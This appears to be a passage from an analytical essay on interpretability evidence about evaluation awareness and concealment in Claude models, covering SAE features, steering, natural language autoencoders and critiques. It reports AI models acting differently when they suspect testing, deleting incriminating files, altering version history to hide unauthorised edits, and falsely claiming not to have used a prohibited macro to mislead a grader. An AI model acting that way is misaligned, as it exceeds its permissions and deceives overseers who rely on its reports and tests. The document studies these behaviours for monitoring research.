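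A feature that causes cover-ups could fail in the same way. If it drives only one method of hiding things, it will be inactive when the model uses another. To be useful for monitoring, a feature must stay associated with cover-ups in the conditions where the developer will use it, and a causal role is only one reason to expect that. Training can also break the association. If a developer penalises the model whenever the feature is active, the model may learn to stop deleting logs but still cover things up.

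### Claude Sonnet 4.5: finding the features

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, includes what the company believed to be the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. A white-box audit examines the model's internal activations as well as its behaviour. This audit focused on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, the tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

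The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots, then ranked features by how much their average activation rose from an early snapshot to the final model. Four features stood out on tests for misalignment. Their labels were "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety".

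One set of tests used synthetic honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In these tests, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's remarks about being in a test. Activations on ordinary documents barely changed, so a general increase in these features' activation is unlikely.

The ranking also contained many features of a kind that often misleads researchers. The ten features that increased most on the honeypots included ones for word fragments, document formatting, colons after JSON field names, and JavaScript syntax. Only two of the four highlighted features were in that top ten, though all four were in the top ten for a set of blackmail scenarios. On random chat questions, most of the top ten were features for the markers that separate user and assistant turns. The researchers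 highlighted the four features because their labels seemed relevant.

These activations support only the conclusion that the final model represented the honeypot scenarios more strongly as fake or artificial than the early snapshot did. The scenarios were artificial, so a feature that responds to fake text could be active on them even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained the model on very similar scenarios.

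### Suppressing evaluation awareness

To test whether these representations affected behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 directions at every token. Ten were the decoder directions of SAE features: the original four and six others found less systematically, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario".

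They tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent, and discarded garbled transcripts. As a control, they steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones.

On the 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said it might be in a test. Steering against any of the 14 directions significantly reduced such remarks. For some directions, the model also misbehaved, on up to 8 or 9% of prompts. Steering with the random features reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehavior.

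| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

In a separate experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, using 50 sets of instructions. Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, or the direction for fictional scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour much more than suppressing random features did. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing bad goals of its own. In one case, it kept a mine at full production after receiving information that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

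These results come from intervening on the model, and the random-feature control makes general damage a less likely explanation. But the control matches only the SAE features. The researchers did not give the four contrastive directions a standard length, so some of those edits may have been larger than the random ones. In one transcript, the model deletes incriminating files after the researchers suppressed a contrastive direction, and Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may simply have degraded the model's reasoning. A stricter control would use features that are equally active on the honeypots but have unrelated labels, such as the one for JSON colons.

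The 8 or 9% figure is the highest of 14 results on the same prompts, at steering strengths chosen to produce large effects, so selection has probably inflated it. Even without selection, 8 cases in 100 give a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's rate. The figure also doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because it comes from steering the model in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

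### Did the features affect the unsteered model?

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, so the researchers also looked for signs that the features mattered when nobody edited them. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot prompt from an earlier snapshot of the model, which occasionally misbehaved even without steering. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Activations on the prompt alone were even weaker predictors.

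Anthropic treats the prompt-only result as some evidence that the features help cause remarks about tests. Measuring activation only on the prompt rules out the possibility that the features were reacting to the answer. But this part of the evidence consists only of activations, so it doesn't rule out a common cause. A clumsily written scenario could activate the features and separately make the model more careful.

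Anthropic also found that the "Fake or suspicious content" feature became more active during training, and that suppressing it increased misbehaviour. From this, Anthropic concludes that the rise in activation is likely to be partly responsible for the model's better behaviour on such tests. This is plausible, but the suppression may have changed the feature's activation much more than training did. A more direct test would set the feature in the final model to its average activation in the early snapshot and count the misaligned actions again.

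### Hua's criticism

The features might also affect behaviour without involving evaluation awareness. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua, who was working on a similar project, welcomed the experiments but suspected that "Fake or suspicious content" affects refusals by another route. The feature may represent the user as untrustworthy, which would make the model refuse more often whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

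The researchers had considered a related explanation, that a direction might mix evaluation awareness with good or bad behaviour. They thought it unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention ethics and the features' examples didn't seem to be about it. This answers only part of Hua's point because, as he notes, a later layer could read the feature's direction and write to the refusal direction even if the two are at right angles.

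The contrastive directions are a better answer, because a sentence about a fictional scenario has little to do with distrust of the user, and suppressing the fictional-scenario direction also increased concerning behaviour. To check Hua's explanation of the SAE feature, researchers could suppress the feature on realistic requests for help with a scam that show no sign of being a test. If the model became more willing to help, distrust of the user would explain at least part of the effect.

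Hua doubts that the distinction matters much here. He mainly wants to know whether a steered model pursues misaligned goals without prompting, a question only loosely related to refusals. Still, he thinks the experiment would be more convincing with a direction unrelated to "evilness". He also asks what share of the features related to evaluation became more active during training, which would show how selective the choice of four features was.

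One reply in the thread suggested improving the contrasting prompts by pairing a real user's request with an imitation that a language model writes from a summary of it. Comparing activations on the two would give a direction that reflects the subtle signs that a prompt is a test. Hua thought the open-weight models of the time couldn't detect such signs, and that the extra differences between the texts would add noise.

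### Contrasting prompts in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, using both contrasting prompts and SAE features. According to Hua, steering again reduced remarks about being tested but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on chats in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution, rather than on honeypot-like prompts. Hua guesses that this training made the model's good behaviour depend less on the thought that it was being tested. This explanation fits both results, but the two models also differ in other ways.

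He would have liked steering to eliminate the remarks altogether, because that would make him more confident that it had also suppressed unspoken awareness. Another commenter objected that a direction might eliminate the remarks just by making the model less inclined to say controversial things, leaving its awareness intact. Hua replied that the two effects should be closely correlated when the direction comes from contrasting prompts instead of from examples of the remarks. Neither had a measure of unspoken awareness that could settle the question.

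Anthropic proposed such a measure for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation vector into a written explanation, and the other reconstructs the vector from that explanation. The reconstruction loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, though a warm start on text summaries and a further penalty help keep it readable. The autoencoders they tested reproduced 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

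To measure unspoken awareness, the researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens of an answer. They counted the answer as "aware" if a language model judged that any explanation referred to a test. This judge agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 explanations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of answers counted as "aware", and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as "aware", and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

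### Checks by independent methods

The explanations often contain false details. For example, one text was about Korean historical records, but the explanation named a Korean historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model believed.

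They therefore tested whether the measure changed when the model's awareness should have changed. They steered Opus 4.6 with directions computed from a prompt that described it as undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. On six evaluations, steering towards the idea of a test increased the measure and steering away reduced it. In the audit, the researchers had steered away from this idea on nine alignment evaluations. The model showed almost no awareness on six of them before steering, and on the other three, stronger steering reduced both measured awareness and the model's remarks. When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven.

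The rewritten prompts are the more independent check, because steering adds a direction associated with testing to the same activations that the autoencoder reads. The researchers describe their measure as useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure detected less awareness than the model had stated. It also does not show whether the unspoken awareness changed what the model did.

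Two other experiments tested effects on the output. In one, the user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the explanations. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when it was steered with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to promote, so this is good evidence that the representation of the reward influenced the choice. However, the experiment covers only one artificial prompt, and the researchers found the behaviour on it to be brittle.

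In the other experiment, a calculation tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer, 492, and the model reported the right one, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution analysis of SAE features supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They might have concluded that it had planned to deceive if they had read only the most alarming explanation.

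Reading activations can also lead to useful discoveries without any intervention. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations of the model's activations referred to that language long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They found training examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

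SAE features were less helpful in a test of automated auditing, in which an AI agent had to discover that a model had been trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. SAEs did not reliably improve the agent's success rate. They revealed features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected these biases. A developer who uses features to search for unknown problems can find only the concepts that the SAE has learned.

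### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring activations during training and on overly aggressive actions. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, describes the monitoring as an automated search of training transcripts that uses SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. This search only observes activations, and people can check the transcripts it flags.

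A few early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one case, described in kenhuangus's newsletter about the card, the model edited files without permission and altered the version history to conceal the changes. Features associated with "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active during the relevant reasoning, and kenhuangus treats this as confirmation of what the behaviour implied.

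The activations support the claim that information about concealment was present, but not that the concealment features helped cause the cover-up. A model that is hiding a change is processing text about hiding a change, so a feature for concealment would probably be active whether it helped cause the action or only represented it. To show that the features helped cause the cover-up, researchers would have to suppress them just before it began and compare the result with that of suppressing other equally active features.

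Anthropic uses causal language elsewhere in the card, in a heading that refers to "Internal representations mediating destructive actions". *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary, reports that the company used gradient attributions to identify causally important features. Attributions are stronger evidence than activations, but showing mediation also requires comparing natural inputs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another case from the same model's training. The instructions prohibited macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The written explanations of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although nothing in its output did. The false statement is visible in the script, but the only evidence of the motive comes from the explanations. Repeating the edit from "reward"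 to "penalty" here could show whether the idea of a grader affects the decision to add the line.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. If developers discard the transcripts where it does this, they have fewer left to judge the model by, so they may depend more on experiments that suppress evaluation awareness. These experiments will have to be repeated for each model, because suppression increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 but made little difference in Opus 4.5.
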